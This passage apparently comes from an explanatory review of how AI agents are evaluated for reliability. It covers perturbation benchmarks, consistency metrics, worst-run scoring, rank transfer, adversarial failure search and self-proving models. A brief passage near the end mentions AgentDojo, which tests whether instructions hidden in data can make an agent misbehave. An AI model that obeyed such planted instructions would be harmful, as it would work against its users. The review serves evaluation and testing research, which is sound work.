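| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 | 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 | 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 | 23.0 | 28.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 | 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 | 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 | 8.3 | 48.1% |
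| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 | 7.1 | 40.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 | 7.1 | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 | 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 | 18.7 | 22.1% |
| Average | 70.3 | 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 | 18.4 | 26.4% |

Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max have the same original score on APEX-Agents, 64.0, but Qwen3.8-Max's score falls almost three times as much on the altered tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has the highest original score but ranks seventh on the altered tasks. A model whose score falls only slightly can still score low. Kimi-K3's score falls by only 2.5%, but its altered score of 39.0 is below DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 47.0.

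Each original score comes from only 25 runs, so it could be several points off, and the two models at 64.0 may not be equal. If a model's original score was high by luck, its drop will also look larger than it was, although luck is unlikely to explain a drop of 41 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the changes it was tested on, which may have helped it, but its score still fell 24.7% on Toolathlon.

The most harmful change depended on the benchmark. For the five models with separate scores for each kind of change, false procedures did slightly more damage than any other change on APEX-Agents. On Toolathlon, missing information in the user's request did by far the most damage. The lowest of the 12 separate averages would reveal this weakness, which an average over all 12 changes hides. The lowest score on each task would be harder to interpret because each version of a task ran only once. An agent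 that completes a task with probability 0.9 under every change has only a 28% chance of succeeding under all 12.

Xu and colleagues also read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after completing the original. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong, and it did not suspect its inputs in any of the 30. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was to accept a false value and use it in the final answer. The changes also affected token use, which success rates do not measure. When Hunyuan-3-High succeeded on an altered task, it used 73% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) on average than on an original one. The median hardly changed, so most of the increase came from a few very long runs.

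### Reliability over two years of models

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, first posted in February 2026 and later updated with newer models, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 165 tasks of GAIA, which require web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. They ran each task five times unchanged, then with five paraphrases of the request, with tools that failed 20% of the time, and with reformatted data. From these runs they calculated 12 measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

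The measure of outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task with four successes in five runs scores 0.36. A task with five failures in five runs scores 1, because the measure is designed to capture consistency regardless of how good the agent is.

Robustness is the agent's success rate under altered conditions divided by its ordinary success rate, capped at 1. The cap biases the score downward when results are noisy. If a paraphrase has no real effect, chance can lower the score below 1 but cannot raise it above 1.

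The researchers found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Most models handled tool failures and reformatted data well, but many did worse when the request was reworded. Models that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The study covers two benchmarks with one software setup each, so other setups could give different results.

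Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because, they argue, an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. AI safety researchers who argue for worst-case standards share this concern. But the separate safety score also relies on an average. It multiplies the probability of a violation by the average severity of violations and subtracts the result from 1. An agent with violations of the highest severity in 1% of tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.99, as one with minor violations in 4%.

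They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Such errors affect a minimum more than an average. If one task in 50 has a wrong answer key, an agent that solves every task still averages 0.98, but its lowest task score is 0.

### The lowest of 50 runs

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, September 2026) reports each model's lowest score and the average of its worst 20% of runs, as well as the mean. The agents had to collect trade records from a simulated data service that introduced errors and duplicates. In the original benchmark, the surrounding software handled most of these problems, and the scoring program checked the form of the answer rather than its content. Two leading models scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

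Zhang and colleagues then left those decisions to the model and scored its records against the true ones on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested eight models on five tasks with ten random seeds each. GPT-5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had similar mean scores, 0.930 and 0.924. Haiku's worst ten runs averaged 0.799, with a low of 0.787, while GPT-5's worst ten averaged 0.720, with a low of 0. But GPT-5 scored at least 0.9 in 72% of its runs, compared with 60% for Haiku. Which model is better therefore depends on whether the user cares more about avoiding very bad runs or getting very good ones.

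GPT-5's minimum depends on one or two runs, because three scores of 0 among its worst ten would have kept their average from exceeding 0.7. If GPT-5 scores 0 in one run out of 50 on average, another 50 runs would include no zeros about 36% of the time. Haiku's 50 runs without a zero do not rule out a true rate of zeros of up to about 6%. The average of the worst ten runs depends less on any single run than the minimum does.

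GPT-4o ranked fifth by mean, with 0.805, but also had a minimum of 0. To find out whether this was bad luck, the researchers ran it 30 times on the task with duplicates, and it succeeded 14 times. It corrected a request for the wrong page number in all 14 successes and in none of the 16 failures. Finding the cause of a failure this way gives much stronger evidence of a weakness than a low score alone.

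The list of conditions could also include the surrounding software. On τ-bench, changing only this software moved a model's score by up to 0.267. The comparison used 15 tasks for each combination, so chance could explain much of that difference.

### Whether rankings transfer

A worst-case score on one list of conditions is useful for choosing an agent only if the ranking still holds under other conditions. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., June 2026), a position paper, proposes judging rankings by how well they predict the ranking on new tasks. Its main example is a competition in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. The correlation between teams' ranks on the public tasks and on hidden ones was 0.69 for 20 planning entries and −0.13 for 13 execution entries. The execution result is only suggestive because, with so few entries, its 95% confidence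 interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.45.

The three proposed tests increase in difficulty. The easiest uses tasks held out at random from the same benchmark. The next ranks agents on some kinds of equipment, such as chillers, and checks whether the ranking holds on another, such as hydraulic pumps. The hardest changes the tasks' wording, equipment names or dates, or adds irrelevant details.

Patel and colleagues also suggest a score for each agent:

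α × mean score − β × variation in rank − γ × interquartile range

The interquartile range is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the agent's scores. Rare failures don't affect it, so policies A and B both have an interquartile range of 0.

The researchers have not yet chosen the weights α, β and γ, and they ran no new experiments. They said in advance that one result that would refute their position is rank correlations that do not fall below 0.85 on at least two of the three tests. Evaluators could use the same tests to compare worst-case and average scores by ranking agents both ways on public tasks and checking which ranking better matches the hidden results.

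### Searching for failures

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2018) was an early demonstration that deliberately searching for an agent's failures can find them much faster than random testing. The agents either drove a simulated car or kept a simulated humanoid standing, and a crash or a fall counted as a failure. The tester could choose the starting conditions, such as the shape of the track or the humanoid's pose.

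The median humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 random episodes. Training had taken about 300,000 episodes, and even that many random tests would have had about a 7% chance of finding no falls. Failures this rare provide too few examples to train a program to predict them, so the researchers trained one on earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often. To search for a failure, they drew many starting conditions at random, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. The table shows the median results for five agents of each kind.

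| Agent | Random episodes needed to find a failure | Episodes needed with the search | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

For the humanoid, the expected time to find a fall dropped from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

Finding a failure does not show how common it is. To estimate the failure rate, Uesato and colleagues ran risky starting conditions more often than they would normally occur and weighted the results to correct for this, as in the earlier shop example. With 95% confidence, they could estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three using 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000. For driving, they needed 750 episodes instead of 11,000. Searching for bad cases can therefore also improve estimates of the average.

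The researchers also tried to find the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Under random testing, 36 versions never failed, so the results gave no way to choose among them. The predictor helped them choose a version that was more than three times as reliable.

The method assumes that an agent fails in ways related to the failures of its earlier versions. If the agent has a new kind of weakness, the predictor may direct the search elsewhere, and the estimated failure rate may be too low. A search that finds no failures therefore does not prove that an agent is safe.

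In 2020, Lee and colleagues described adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to search for likely failures. AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, tests whether instructions hidden in the data an agent reads can make it misbehave. The AgentPerturb researchers did not choose their changes by looking for each agent's failures, so a targeted search might find worse results.

### Proving each answer

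Testing can reveal failures but cannot show that none remain. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024), published at a conference in 2025 as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*, instead describes self-proving models. These models give an answer and then try to prove it to a verifier, a program that people have written and checked. The verifier may send the model several queries before it accepts or rejects the answer.

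They demonstrated the idea with a model that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6. A short proof is that 6 divides both numbers and 3 × 30 − 84 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 6, so no common divisor can be larger. The wrong answer 3 also divides both numbers, but it has no such proof because adding and subtracting multiples of 84 and 30 always gives a multiple of 6.

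The verifier's guarantee, called soundness, holds for every input. The verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, regardless of which model is trying to prove it or how much computing power that model has. The model's own guarantee is only an average over a particular distribution of inputs. On that distribution, the model gives an answer and proves it to the verifier with probability at least β, so it is correct with probability at least β − s. If β is 0.95 and s is 0.01, the model answers correctly at least 94% of the time.

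The verifier's guarantee still holds when the distribution of inputs shifts, but the model's may not. Suppose a correct, proven answer earns 1, a rejected answer earns 0 and an accepted wrong answer loses L. If the verifier accepts any given wrong answer with probability at most s, the expected reward is at least −s × L under every distribution of inputs, so the evaluator does not have to choose a radius to limit the shift. If s is one in a million and L is 1,000, the lower bound is −0.001. But a model that never proves anything also satisfies this bound, so the bound does not guarantee any useful answers. Repeated attempts also weaken the protection. If s is 0.001 and someone submits wrong answers 100 times, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one can be almost 10%.

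A sound verifier needs an exact definition of a correct answer. Mathematics often has one, and Amit and colleagues note that models that write proofs for checkers such as Lean fit their definition of a self-proving model. Nobody has an equally exact definition of good legal advice or the right time to start vasopressin. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that self-proving models depend on hand-designed verifiers.

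A language model or a person could check a wider range of answers, but with a weaker guarantee. *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that a language model near the limit of its ability may miss a flawed argument or reject a valid one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) acknowledges that its authors' earlier guarantees for human checkers assumed an idealized verifier.

Proofs also cover only the question the model receives. In the 13 AgentPerturb runs where the agent accepted a false value, a verifier given the same value could have approved a correct calculation that led to the wrong result for the user.
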